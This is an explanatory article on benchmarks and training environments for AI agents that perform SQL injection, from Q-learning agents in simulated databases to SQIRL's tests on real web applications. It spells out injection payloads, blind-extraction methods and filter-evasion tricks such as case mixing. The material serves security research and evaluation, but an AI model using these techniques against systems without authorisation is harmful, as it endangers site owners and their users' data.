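# Benchmarks for AI Agents that Attack Web Applications: From Simplified SQL Environments to Realistic Cyber Ranges

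## What are SQL injection, capture-the-flag tasks and reinforcement learning environments?

SQL injection is an attack in which someone types a fragment of a database command into a part of a website meant for ordinary data, such as a search box, and the website passes it to its database as part of a command. Since about 2021, researchers have trained AI agents (programs that choose actions and see their results) to carry out this attack in small simulated environments. Later tests have had language models attack real web software and imitations of whole company networks. How well a score on such a test predicts an agent's success against a production application (web software in use, with real users, data, logins and defences) depends on how much of the real problem the test contains.

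### From browser to database and back

MDN's *Client-server overview*, a tutorial for web developers, follows a request through a site that helps sports coaches pick a team. The coach enters a team name and a number of players in a form. The browser sends these in a request, a short text message with an address that ends in something like `/best?team=my_team_name&show=11`. The web server has no ready-made page for this address, so it passes the request to the web application, which is the site's own code. The application reads the team name and number from the address, fetches the matching players from the database and puts them into a page template. The server then sends the finished page to the browser with a status code, which is 200 if the request succeeded.

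The values in the address don't have to come from the form. Users can change them and send the request again, as MDN points out. Users can also change cookies, the small pieces of data that a browser stores and returns to the site with each request.

The application talks to the database in SQL, a standard language for reading and changing tables of data. Trouble starts when the application builds its SQL command by pasting the user's input into a half-written sentence. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for SQL injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has a textbook case in which logged-in users search a list of their own items. For a user called wiley, the application prepares this command and fills in the search term:

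`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = '...'`

An ordinary search term returns wiley's items of that name. But suppose wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a` into the box. The quotation mark after "name" ends the search term early, and the database reads the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a'`

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and 'a' always equals 'a', so the condition is true for every row and the page lists everybody's items. The standard remedy is a parameterised query, in which the application sends the command and the data to the database separately, so the database doesn't treat a quotation mark in the data as part of the command. Filtering out suspicious characters is weaker because legitimate data can contain them. MITRE gives the example of the surname O'Reilly, which contains an apostrophe that a filter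 would remove.

A real attack is harder than the toy case suggests because the attacker cannot see the command. *Simulating SQL Injection Vulnerability Exploitation Using Q-Learning Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Erdődi, Sommervoll and Zennaro, 2021) divides the attack into seven steps. The attacker first has to find an input that reaches the database, work out how the hidden command encloses it, and continue the command without a syntax error. The next three steps are to learn how the database's answer appears in the page, discover the names of tables and columns, and read the data. The last step, which goes beyond the usual aim, is a further action such as writing a file to the server. Attackers skip and repeat steps because they use each reply to help choose the next request.

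### Five kinds of SQL injection

Security testers usually sort SQL injections into five kinds, by the form of the added command and by what the attacker gets to see.

- In a stacked injection, the attacker closes the site's command with a semicolon and adds a whole new one. The attacker sees ordinary pages whose content varies with the command. Some databases, Microsoft SQL Server among them, accept several commands in one go, while others return an error.
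- A union-based injection uses the SQL keyword UNION to append the results of a second query to those of the site's own. The attacker sees the extra data on the page itself. The two queries must return the same number of columns, with matching types.
- An error-based injection works on sites that display the database's error messages. The attacker provokes errors and reads table names, column names or data out of the message text.
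- In a Boolean blind injection, the attacker sees no data and no errors, only which of two pages comes back: one if the injected condition is true, the other if it is false.
- In a time-based blind injection, even the page stays the same. The attacker injects a condition that makes the database pause when it is true, and sees only how long the reply takes.

The two blind kinds of injection need far more requests than the union-based kind. There are 95 printable ASCII characters, so identifying one through yes-or-no questions takes up to seven requests, and a 20-character secret takes up to 140. A union-based injection can show the same secret in a single reply once the attacker has found the right command. Time-based injection can need even more requests, because a busy network also slows replies and attackers repeat each question to be sure of the answer. A budget (the limit on steps, tokens,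 time or money for one attempt) that is generous for a union-based injection can therefore be too small for a blind one.

### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a security exercise in which the organisers hide a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system. Producing the flag shows that an attack worked. The format began in contests between people. The first widely known one took place at the DEF CON hacker conference in 1996. In "Jeopardy" contests, participants solve separate puzzles for points. In attack-defence contests, teams break into each other's systems while protecting their own.

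Most tests of AI agents use the simplified Jeopardy style, in which a task has a fixed target, no defenders and one unmistakable sign of success. Erdődi and colleagues observe that a real attacker may have only a vague objective and may face defenders who notice the attack and respond.

Flags make CTF tasks convenient for automated scoring because a program can check an answer by comparing two strings, without a human judge. *unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer et al., 2026), which generates CTF tasks for training language models, uses flags because the resulting reward is "mechanical and unambiguous". Its flags contain at least eight bytes, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities, so guessing is hopeless. Some tasks use a fixed flag, which a model could simply repeat if it has seen a published solution. Others create a new flag each time the system starts, so an old answer no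 longer works.

A flag also lets the tester check an agent's success without relying on the agent's own report. In its engineering guidance of January 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome. The transcript is the full record of what an agent wrote and did, and the outcome is the final state of the environment. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The part of a benchmark that checks whether a claimed attack had its effect is called the verifier, and in a CTF it can be a single line of code.

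Checking for the flag verifies only the end result. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) raises this as a problem for training in particular. If capturing the flag is the only test of a good run, the model learns to imitate the steps in that run without anyone having examined them.

CTF collections also cover much more than websites. InterCode-CTF, the first interactive CTF environment for language-model agents, appeared in 2023 with 100 tasks from a contest for school pupils, of which GPT-4 solved 40. It is now a common benchmark, along with the university-level NYU CTF Bench and the professional-level Cybench. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 323 tasks in the versions of these three benchmarks that it used, and only 24 are web tasks. The rest cover cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics and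 other areas, so an agent's overall CTF score can rise a lot without the agent getting better at attacking web applications.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a way of training an agent by trial and error. The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states *S*, the situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions *A* open to the agent;
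- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state once the agent has acted;
- a reward function *R*, which returns a number for each action taken in each state.

"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the system got there. For SQL injection, an action is a request to the website, and the agent receives a reward when it retrieves the flag. One action and its result make a step. An episode is one attempt, from a fresh start until the agent succeeds or reaches a stopping limit.

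The agent's policy is its rule for picking the next action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return, where the return of an episode is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

*r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t*, the *T* above the sum is the last step (by custom, the same letter as the transition function), and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose each failed request loses the agent 1 point, the flag earns 10, and γ is 0.9. An agent that gets the flag on its third request has a return of −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, while one that needs six requests gets about 1.8. Shorter attacks therefore earn higher returns, without anyone having to describe what a short attack looks like.

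Designers can build the same preference into the reward. In unix-ctf, each flag earns 15 points by default, and each turn and each wrong submission subtracts 1. An agent that finds three flags in twelve turns with one wrong submission therefore scores 32. Bradway and colleagues also hide eight flags in each system instead of one. With a single flag, an agent at the start of training rarely succeeds, so nearly every attempt gets the same low score and the training method cannot distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

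An attacker sees only the pages the server returns, not the server's state. Researchers call this a partially observable process. One solution is to treat the agent's whole history of requests and replies as the state, as Erdődi and colleagues at the University of Oslo did in their simulated SQL environment.

### Small trained policies and language-model agents

The same terms apply to two very different kinds of agent. One is a small trained policy, which can be as simple as a table that estimates, for every pair of state and action, how much reward the action will eventually bring. The policy chooses from a list of actions that its designers wrote in advance. It starts with no information about SQL and learns only from the rewards in its environment, often over a very large number of episodes.

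A language-model agent is built on a model already trained on a vast amount of text, including explanations of SQL injection. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) formulates the agent's instructions, observations and actions as natural language, and the true state of the environment as hidden from the agent. The agent usually reasons before it acts. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model writes a chain of thought and then an action, and the environment executes the action and returns the next observation. Software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies its tools, memory and instructions. For instance, the scaffold of Zhuo and colleagues gives the model debugging tools and a connection to remote servers, and stops it after 40 turns.

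Success therefore means something different for a small policy than for a language model. A small policy that solves an injection task has learned the solution in that environment, from a list of actions that already contained the necessary pieces. A language model writes the request itself and may solve the same task on its first try, without any training on it. It is then unclear how much of the solution the model worked out and how much it recalled.

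### Training environments, benchmarks and cyber ranges

An environment is the system an agent acts on, together with the rules for what the agent can do, what information it receives and what counts as success. Researchers use environments both to train agents and to test them. Training requires many tasks, and it does no harm to help the agent with them. A benchmark requires tasks the agent has not practised on, and it must test every agent under the same conditions.

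CTF-Dojo keeps training challenges separate from test challenges. Zhuo and colleagues assembled 658 CTF challenges for training and removed three that also appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use. Two language models then attempted the challenges, sometimes with hints from published solutions. Such hints would invalidate a benchmark's scores, but in training they produced more successful runs to learn from. The team also varied details such as port numbers and file locations between attempts. The models solved 274 of the challenges. The researchers removed the hints from 486 successful runs and trained other models to imitate those runs. The trained models' scores rose by up to 9.9 percentage points on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench.

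Fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to training because they contain a limited number of tasks. Cybench, for example, has 40. Bradway and colleagues built a generator that creates new tasks by hiding flags with 155 different techniques. Training on these tasks raised a small model's success rate from 11.6% to 43.6% on held-out tasks from the same generator. The trained model also solved 32 of 100 tasks on InterCode-CTF, which other people had written. They report that training mainly changed which of those tasks the model solved, with the largest gain in forensics. The improvement on generated tasks would therefore have been a poor predictor of the result on InterCode-CTF.

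Most CTF tasks present one puzzle on one system. A cyber range is an isolated network of machines that imitates an organisation's systems, where people, and now agents, practise attack and defence. According to NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency, a range may combine real hardware and software with virtual components, and may simulate internet traffic, web pages and email. On a range, a flaw in a web application may give the attacker only a foothold, the first point of control inside the network. The next stage, post-exploitation, includes finding passwords there and moving on to other machines. Tasks that end at the first flag don't include this stage.

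## How does a simplified SQL environment work, and what does success in it show?

Erdődi and colleagues published their simulated SQL environment in 2021. As far as they knew, researchers had until then used machine learning to detect SQL injection but never to carry it out. The environment is small enough to analyze completely, and a few lines of arithmetic are enough to show how good its trained agents are.

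### The hidden query and the 51 actions

Every episode begins with a new random database. It has up to five ordinary tables (Table1, Table2 and so on), each with up to five columns and five rows of filler data. One more table, Flagtable, has a single column named flag, and that column contains the flag. The environment also draws a hidden query, the SQL command into which the imaginary website pastes the agent's input. It might be this one, where the input replaces the dots:

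`SELECT Column3, Column4 FROM Table2 WHERE Column1 = '...'`

An attacker needs to know what encloses the input in this query and how many columns the query selects. The input may be enclosed in single quotes, as here, in double quotes, or in nothing. The escape character, which closes the input early, is therefore a single quote, a double quote, or no character. A union-based injection has to match the number of columns.

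The agent doesn't write its own SQL. Erdődi and colleagues assume that it already has the general form of the solution: an escape character, the words `UNION SELECT`, the word `flag` once for each column, and then `FROM Flagtable#`. (The hash sign makes the database ignore whatever follows.) From this form they derived a list of 51 ready-made inputs, which are the agent's only actions:

- Six escape probes, two for each escape character, such as `' and 1=1#`. They test whether the escape character is right.
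- Thirty column probes, ten for each escape character. They test how many columns the hidden query selects.
- Fifteen injections, one for each combination of three escape characters and five column counts. In any episode, exactly one of them captures the flag.

The column probes are unnecessary because the injection itself tests the number of columns. If three is the right number, a probe with three columns only confirms it, while an injection with three columns also captures the flag.

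After each request, the agent receives an empty page (a negative answer), some data (a positive answer), or the flag, which ends the episode. The flag earns 10 points and every other request loses 1, so the agent's total score before discounting is positive if it finds the flag within ten requests. Erdődi and colleagues call the exact values arbitrary, because any large reward with a small penalty per request would push the agent towards short attacks.

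According to *Modelling SQL Injection Using Reinforcement Learning*, the README file for the project's published code, both of the paper's simulations run on synthetic SQL server simulators, so they involve no real website or database.

Although the databases are random, they give the agent only 15 different puzzles, one for each combination of three escape characters and five column counts. The agent never needs the number of tables, the number of rows or the filler data, and Erdődi and colleagues note that only the number of columns affects the difficulty. An agent that trains for a million episodes meets each puzzle about 67,000 times, if all are equally likely, and the test episodes draw on the same 15. Erdődi and colleagues rightly say that the agent has to learn a general strategy instead of one fixed solution, but that strategy only has to cover puzzles the agent has already practised.

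### How the agent learns

The simpler of the two learning methods in the paper is tabular Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for every history it has met, meaning the set of requests it has sent in the episode and whether each answer was positive or negative. For each history *h* and action *a*, the table contains a number *Q(h, a)*, the agent's current estimate of the return it will get if it takes that action next. After every step, the agent corrects one entry:

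$$Q(h_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(h_t,a_t) + \eta\left[r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(h_{t+1},a) - Q(h_t,a_t)\right]$$

The expression in brackets compares the old estimate with a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves towards the new value. Erdődi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.9.

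If all estimates start at 0 and an injection captures the flag, the episode ends with no future rewards to count, and the estimate for that injection rises to 0 + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = 1. A second success from the same history raises it to 1.9, and if the injection always succeeds there, the estimate climbs towards 10. The estimates for earlier requests then rise because those requests lead to the injection. A failed request that leads to a certain win has a value of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so a probe can acquire a high value without ever earning a reward itself.

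During training, the agents picked one of the 51 actions at random in a tenth of their steps, because an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could keep repeating a mediocre strategy and never try anything else. They did not pick actions at random in the tests.

With the hidden query shown above, a good episode could go like this:

1. `" and 1=1#` produces an empty page, so the double quote is wrong.
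2. `' and 1=1#` produces data, so the single quote is right.
3. `' UNION SELECT flag FROM Flagtable#` doesn't produce the flag, because it asks for one column and the hidden query selects two.
4. `' UNION SELECT flag, flag FROM Flagtable#` captures the flag.

The last input turns the website's command into this:

`SELECT Column3, Column4 FROM Table2 WHERE Column1 = '' UNION SELECT flag, flag FROM Flagtable#'`

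The agent's rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 10, which give a return of about 4.6 after discounting. At first, however, the agent has no reason to choose this order. It sees the 51 inputs only as numbered options, and nothing marks number 1 as a probe or number 17 as an injection. Early in training, the agents sent far more than 51 requests per episode because they often repeated requests that had already failed.

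Because people can read a table, Erdődi and colleagues could look up what one trained agent had learned to do after its first probe, which tested the double quote. After a positive answer, the agent strongly preferred injections that begin with a double quote. After a negative answer, it almost always tested a different escape character next. Both choices make sense, and the agent learned them from rewards alone. Even after a million episodes, though, it still gave some weight to requests that the first answer had ruled out.

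### Results for the table and the neural network

Erdődi and colleagues trained ten tabular agents for a million episodes each, then tested each on 100 more. The agents needed between 4 and 5 requests on average. Episodes took as few as 2 requests with good luck and 6 or 7 with bad luck. One agent took 8 requests in 2% of its episodes, which is a small mistake because two probes and five injections are always enough.

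The tables became very large for such a small problem. Each of the 51 actions can be untried, positive or negative, so there are in principle 3<sup>51</sup> histories, about two trillion trillion. Most of them can't occur, and the agents stored only those they encountered. Even so, a finished table had about 1.75 million rows and took up about a gigabyte. When two histories differ only in a useless probe, the table still treats them as unrelated, so what an agent learns from one doesn't carry over to the other. A slightly longer list of actions would make the method impractical, as the authors acknowledge.

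They therefore also tried deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the same values. The network took up only hundreds of kilobytes. It learns from small random samples of the agent's past steps, called batches. At the software's default size of 32 steps, a batch could easily contain no captured flag, so the team also tried 51. They trained ten agents with each batch size for a million steps, or roughly 100,000 episodes, and tested them on 1,000 episodes.

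With a batch size of 51, all ten agents learned good policies and again averaged between 4 and 5 requests. With a batch size of 32, four of the ten failed. The median over all ten agents was 6 requests, but the mean was 214.4, probably because agents looped in some episodes until they reached the step limit. The six successful agents averaged 4.895 requests, close to the tabular agents' 4.795.

The environment was the same in both cases, so the difference in how reliable the method looked came from a single number in the training settings. Reporting only the median would have hidden most of the problem, as would testing a single agent that happened to be one of the six good ones. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity and found that two-thirds gave too little attention to differences between training runs. They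 recommend training at least five agents and preferably twenty or more. By that standard, Erdődi and colleagues were more careful than most, and they also published the failed runs in full.

### What the environment leaves out

Erdődi and colleagues divide an SQL injection attack into seven stages (see Section 1) and say that their environment models stages 2, 3, 5 and 6. The table compares each stage with what remains of it in the environment.

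| Stage of the attack | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1. Find an input that reaches the database | Nothing: the site has one input, and it is vulnerable |
| 2. Work out how the command encloses the input | Choose among three escape characters |
| 3. Continue the command without a syntax error | Choose from inputs whose syntax the designers have already worked out |
| 4. Learn how the database's answer appears in the page | Nothing: the environment sorts every answer into one of three classes |
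| 5. Discover the names of tables and columns, and the number and types of columns | Find the number of columns, from 1 to 5 |
| 6. Read the data | Send the right injection |
| 7. Act further, for example by writing a file to the server | Nothing: the episode ends at the flag |

Even the four modelled stages are simplified. Stage 3 takes no separate effort, since an input with the right escape character already fits the hidden query apart from the column count. In stage 5, a real attacker may have to search the database's catalogue for the names of interesting tables, but here every injection already includes the names `flag` and `Flagtable`. Tables in the environment contain three types of data, but an injection only has to match the number of columns, not their types.

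The omitted stages can take more work than the modelled ones. If a website has 20 inputs and one is vulnerable, an attacker who tries three escape characters on each input may need 60 requests to find the vulnerable one, before even starting on the problem that the agents solve in 5 requests. Stage 4 can take as much work, for instance if the site permits only a blind injection.

The setting as a whole is also simplified. It has no defenders, as in other Jeopardy-style tasks, and no fake flags to mislead the agent. The site passes each input to a single query without checking or changing it, and the database always permits `UNION`. The task is harder in one way, because the site never displays error messages that the agent could learn from.

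Of these assumptions, unchecked input may inflate the agents' results the most. If the website removed quotation marks, no injection on the list would work for the two of three escape options in which quotes enclose the input. More training wouldn't help, because the list contains no alternatives. McFadden and colleagues measured the effect of such checks on SQIRL, a later agent that builds its own inputs. SQIRL found 88.5% of the vulnerabilities on sites that left the input alone, but only 41.1% on sites that sanitised it (removed or altered dangerous parts), even though it had trained on both kinds. A version trained only on unsanitised input did about as well on the first kind of site, at 88.7%, but found only 29.8% on the second.

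### Comparison with a simple script

To judge whether an average of 4.8 requests is impressive, we need to know how well a simpler method does with the same list of 51 actions. McFadden and colleagues recommend comparing any trained agent against both random actions and a different method that has the same information and options.

Only one of the 51 inputs captures the flag, so an agent that picks at random, and may repeat itself, needs 51 requests on average. An agent that tries each input at most once needs about half as many. Erdődi and colleagues put this figure at 25.5, and it is exactly 26 if the successful request counts too. The trained agents are more than five times as fast, so they have clearly learned something. The advantage over random actions isn't always this large. In McFadden and colleagues' own experiment with agents that disguise malware, random actions achieved a large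 part of the trained agents' performance.

For the other comparison, imagine a fixed script with no learning in it. It first tests one escape character. If the answer is negative, it tests another, and if that fails too, only the third is left. The script therefore needs one probe in a third of the episodes and two probes in the rest:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 2 = \tfrac{5}{3}$$

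Then it sends the injections for one column, two columns and so on until it gets the flag. If all counts from 1 to 5 are equally likely, this takes 3 requests on average. The total averages 5/3 + 3, or about 4.67 requests, and never exceeds 7. The script is slightly faster than the trained agents, a few of which sometimes need 8 requests.

A better script may be possible. Erdődi and colleagues note that two actions with the same escape character can't receive one positive and one negative answer in the same episode. If this also applies to injections with the wrong number of columns, then an injection reveals as much about the escape character as a probe does, and it might also capture the flag. A script that skips the probes and sends one-column injections first would need an average of 3, 4 or 5 requests, depending on which escape character is right, and 4 overall. This agrees with Erdődi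 and colleagues' estimate that an optimal policy takes between 4 and 5 requests.

| Method | Average number of requests |
|---|---|
| Random choice with repeats | 51 |
| Working through the list in random order | 26 |
| Deep Q-learning, batch size 32, all ten agents | 214.4 |
| Deep Q-learning, batch size 32, the six successful agents | 4.895 |
| Tabular Q-learning | 4.795 |
| Script with probes, then injections | 4.67 |
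| Script with injections only (if wrong column counts still get a positive answer) | 4 |

The scripts' figures depend on how often each column count occurs. Erdődi and colleagues write that they draw the number of columns uniformly from 1 to 5, but in their general description they say the hidden query selects more than one. If the counts run only from 2 to 5, the script with probes needs about 4.17 requests, and the trained agents fall further behind. Such ambiguity is common. McFadden and colleagues found that 39 of the 66 papers they examined left some part of the environment unclear.

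The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because whoever writes the script already knows what an escape character is. The agents started with 51 options that meant nothing to them and had to learn from rewards that some requests reveal which others are worth sending. That learning is the paper's main result, but after a million training episodes the agents were no better at attacking this particular website than a few lines of code.

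### What a score of 4.8 requests measures

Every episode has a solution, which is always on the list, so an agent that never repeats a request is certain to capture the flag within 51 requests, even if it has learned nothing. The score measures how quickly an agent eliminates wrong options, but not whether it could find a flaw that nobody had listed for it. On a real website, an attacker doesn't know in advance whether there is a flaw to find.

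Erdődi, Sommervoll and Zennaro did most of the hard work of SQL injection when they wrote the list of options for the agents. The shortest injection that begins with a quotation mark, `' UNION SELECT flag FROM Flagtable#`, is 35 characters long. There are about 10<sup>69</sup> strings of that length in printable ASCII, and very few of them would work. The researchers used their knowledge of SQL to narrow the possibilities to 51 options, and the agents learned in which order to try them.

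This also limits a claim that Erdődi made in an interview for The Daily Swig's *Academics use reinforcement learning to automate the SQLi-exploitation process*. He said that existing attack tools follow predefined rules, whereas the great advantage of reinforcement learning is that "the attack logic is not defined and not static". In this environment, the agent learns the order of the requests, but people wrote every request in advance. Learning the order would matter on a target where no expert could write down a good one beforehand, but an expert can easily do that for only 15 puzzles.

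The environment does support a narrower conclusion. Both learning methods coped with incomplete information, a choice between gathering more of it and attacking at once, and a reward that often arrived only after several failed requests, although the deep method was unreliable at its default setting. Success on such an easy task is a reason to try something harder, though failure would have been a reason to doubt the whole approach. The paper describes the results as preliminary, "proof-of-concept" support for the idea that such agents could one day help with security testing, and adds that real cases are more complex and pose a significant challenge for both modelling and learning.

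"Our first approach was only a proof of concept," Erdődi told The Daily Swig. He said the team had made its assumptions only to reduce the complexity of a first attempt, since every further option increases both the number of actions and the number of situations an agent can meet. The paper proposes three ways to make the task more realistic: a larger set of actions, possibly assembled from smaller parts; other kinds of injection, such as error-based and time-based ones; and raw web pages in place of the three ready-sorted answers. Later environments adopted some of these proposals.

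## Do richer training environments carry over to real applications?

*SQIRL* (Al Wahaibi, Foley and Maffeis, 2023) tested a trained SQL injection agent on 14 real web applications. The agent found 33 flaws, but a version that acted at random found 32 of them, so most of the success came from the feedback and building blocks its designers supplied. Other agents, trained on simulated networks, succeeded on virtual machines when the simulator's rules were correct, but sometimes failed almost completely when the rules were wrong. Language models trained on capture-the-flag tasks improved on other capture-the-flag tasks, but few of these tasks involve websites.

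### Assembling inputs from smaller parts

Erdődi and colleagues gave their agents 51 ready-made inputs and suggested that later agents might assemble inputs from smaller parts. Del Verme, Sommervoll, Erdődi and colleagues tried this on a similar simulated website in *SQL Injections and Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In each attempt, the site used one of three hidden queries with a varying number of columns. The best strategy never needed more than five requests.

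A structured agent, which chose from 25 complete inputs, learned to capture the flag in about 3 requests after about 10,000 training steps, whereas random choice takes 17. An unstructured agent built each input from SQL keywords and a word list, which gave it more than 100,000 possible inputs. It found good solutions only after one to two million requests, 100 to 200 times as much training as the structured agent needed.

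Even the unstructured agent had help from its word list, which contained the names of the secret table and column, and from the environment, which passed on simplified versions of the database's error messages. If an input asked for the wrong number of columns, for example, the agent received the word "columns". On a real website, a million requests at ten per second would take more than a day, and the site's operators would probably notice. Del Verme and colleagues still see advantages in the unstructured approach. They argue that an agent that relies on human knowledge is unlikely to find anything surprising, while an unstructured one can improve as computing power gets cheaper. Their results for both agents come from the simulated site, so they don't show which approach would work better on a real one.

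### Five kinds of injection, and sites with no flaw

In 2023, a team at the University of Oslo broadened the task instead. Its simulated environment covers all five kinds of SQL injection and includes sites with no flaw. The team returned to ready-made actions, partly because agents had needed so much training to learn unstructured ones.

The agent has 65 actions. Thirty-eight are single requests, such as `' or 1=1#`, that help it work out how the site behaves. One action declares that the site has no flaw. The other 26 are exploits, each of which specifies a kind of injection and the details that an attacker would need:

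- three for stacked injections, one for each escape character;
- nine for union-based injections, which combine three escape characters with three column counts;
- six for Boolean blind injections, which combine three escape characters with whether the hidden query's own condition is true or false;
- six for time-based blind injections, with the same combinations;
- two for error-based injections.

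The agent picks an exploit but never carries it out. If the choice is right, the environment counts the flag as captured. Even a Boolean blind injection, which needs many requests on a real site, takes a single action here. The task is therefore a diagnosis with 27 possible answers. The agent loses 1 point for each request and 1,000 for a wrong answer, and earns 1,000 for the right one, so it has good reason to investigate before answering.

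The environment also gives the agent the simulated length of the reply instead of the web page. This is usually a number up to 1,000, and the agent has to work out which differences in length matter. In the earlier environments, the designers sorted the replies into classes in advance. Erdődi and colleagues used three classes, and Del Verme and colleagues used four for their structured agent, which also learned when it had caused an SQL error. The new agent receives special signals if the reply contains the flag, the database's version number or an error message. For time-based injections, it also learns whether the reply was slow.

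The team trained agents on three versions of the task.

| Sites in the environment | Training episodes | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked, union-based, Boolean blind, or no flaw | 1 million | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| The same, plus error-based | 1 million | 999 of 1,000 |
| The same, plus time-based blind | 10 million | 9,998 of 10,000 |

All three failures were Boolean blind injections in which the informative reply happened to be the same length as the uninformative ones, so the site looked safe. The researchers note that such cases sometimes fool human testers too.

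The agents learned to test several possibilities with one request. The first agent's opening request tested both an escape character and a stacked injection. This worked in 32% of the stacked cases, and the agent then gave the right answer with its second action. In others it needed seven or eight actions, because it checked for union-based and Boolean blind injections before it came back to stacked ones. An expert who expected only stacked injections would need about four actions every time. The agent's order makes more sense when any kind of flaw, or none, may be present.

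The third version became much harder when the team added random delays. Each fast reply now had a 5% chance of arriving late, as on a busy network. In an episode of *n* actions, the agent sees *n* − 1 replies before it answers, so the chance of at least one delay is

$$P = 1 - 0.95^{\,n-1}$$

This comes to 37% for ten actions. Success on time-based injections fell to about 96%. After a million training episodes, the agent had met 2.3 million different states, compared with 820,000 without delays, because it treated every delayed reply as a new situation. Repeating a request, as human attackers do, didn't help this agent because its record of the episode couldn't hold a second answer to the same request, a problem that more training wouldn't have solved.

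The test and training episodes came from the same generator, so the high success rates apply to simulated sites with one input, at most one flaw, and a correct answer already on the list.

### SQIRL's sub-tasks and rewards

SQIRL sends real requests to real web software. Its first component, a crawler, follows links through a website and collects the forms and addresses that accept input. The crawler submits a unique string to each input, and SQIRL then searches the database's log for that string. If the string appears there inside an SQL command, the input reaches the database, even if the web page gives no sign of it. The simulated environments leave out this first stage of an attack.

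The log also supplies the agent's feedback. After each request, the agent learns which SQL command the database received and whether it caused an error. Attacks then consist of three sub-tasks:

- *Context escape*: the agent adds or removes basic pieces, such as quotation marks, brackets and comment signs, until the database reads part of the input as a command.
- *Behaviour change*: the agent adds a piece that alters what the query does. SQIRL always uses a harmless instruction to pause, which proves the flaw without touching any data.
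- *Sanitisation escape*: if the application has altered the input to make it safe, the agent rewrites the affected piece in an equivalent form, for example by mixing capital and small letters.

After each request, SQIRL checks the log to decide which sub-task comes next.

The number of available actions grows with the input. At first, the agent can add any of 27 pieces. With one piece in place, it can add another before or after it, or remove it, which makes 2 × 27 + 1 = 55 actions. By the same count, an input of *n* pieces offers 28*n* + 27 actions, or 307 when *n* is ten. An ordinary deep Q-network has one output for each action, so it can't handle a changing number of actions. SQIRL's network instead takes a description of one action at a time (which piece, and where to put it) and estimates that action's value.

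Success earns 0 points and every other request loses 1, so the agent scores best by finding a flaw quickly. Because this reward gives little guidance early in training, Al Wahaibi and colleagues add a curiosity bonus of up to 0.7. One neural network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network, and the bonus is larger when the prediction is poor, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. Four copies of the agent train in parallel, and SQIRL averages what they have learned every 20 episodes.

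### SQIRL's results

Al Wahaibi and colleagues first built a small benchmark of 30 vulnerable inputs and 30 fixed versions of them to test for false alarms. They trained SQIRL on the 20 easiest vulnerable inputs and kept the 10 hardest for testing. SQIRL found all 30 flaws with about 25 requests each and raised no false alarms. At least four of the ten test inputs combined a filter from the training set with a new query, so they were only partly unfamiliar. SQIRL also continued to learn during the tests, at half the usual rate.

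In McFadden and colleagues' later experiment (see Section 2), SQIRL missed most of the flaws on sites that sanitised their input, so its perfect score on 30 samples doesn't mean that it can bypass every filter.

The team tested SQIRL on 14 real applications, ten picked at random from a popular list of open-source programs and four with serious SQL injection flaws reported in 2021. SQIRL found 33 flaws, including 22 zero-days (flaws not yet publicly known), which the team reported to the developers. All 33 were in four of the applications, and 18 were in a single hotel management system. Flaws in one application often resemble each other because the same programmers wrote the code, so the result is less broad than the total suggests.

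The team compared SQIRL with five established scanners, which are programs that search websites for flaws, and with a version of SQIRL that chose its actions at random. They tested each scanner on the 30 samples both with and without the page showing the output most useful to that scanner. This output was error messages for Arachni and Wapiti, and query results for the others. SQIRL needs neither because it reads the log.

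| Tool | Samples found with extra output (of 30) | Samples found without it (of 30) | Real flaws found (of 33) | Requests per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQIRL | – | 30 | 33 | 111 |
| SQIRL, random actions | – | 22 | 32 | 475 |
| ZAP (advanced plug-in for the samples, both plug-ins for real flaws) | 21 | 21 | 25 | 4,414 |
| Sqlmap | 17 | 17 | 22 | 2,281 |
| Arachni | 30 | 0 | 20 | 720 |
| BurpSuite | 22 | 17 | 20 | 211 |
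| Wapiti | 21 | 0 | 6 | 30 |

### Helpful feedback or learned skill?

Arachni matched SQIRL's perfect score on the samples when the pages displayed error messages, but found nothing when they didn't. It mainly works by sending a deliberately broken input and looking for an error message, which many real applications don't display. On one e-learning site, a vulnerable search page returned an ordinary empty result for Arachni's inputs, and Arachni missed the flaw. It still found 20 of the 33 real flaws, so some of the applications presumably did give it usable feedback.

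The easier version of the benchmark ranked two tools in the wrong order. On that version, Arachni detected 30 samples and random SQIRL detected 22, but on real applications Arachni found 20 flaws and random SQIRL found 32. The version without error messages ranked them correctly. Both versions contained the same 30 flaws, so the change in ranking came from the output on the page.

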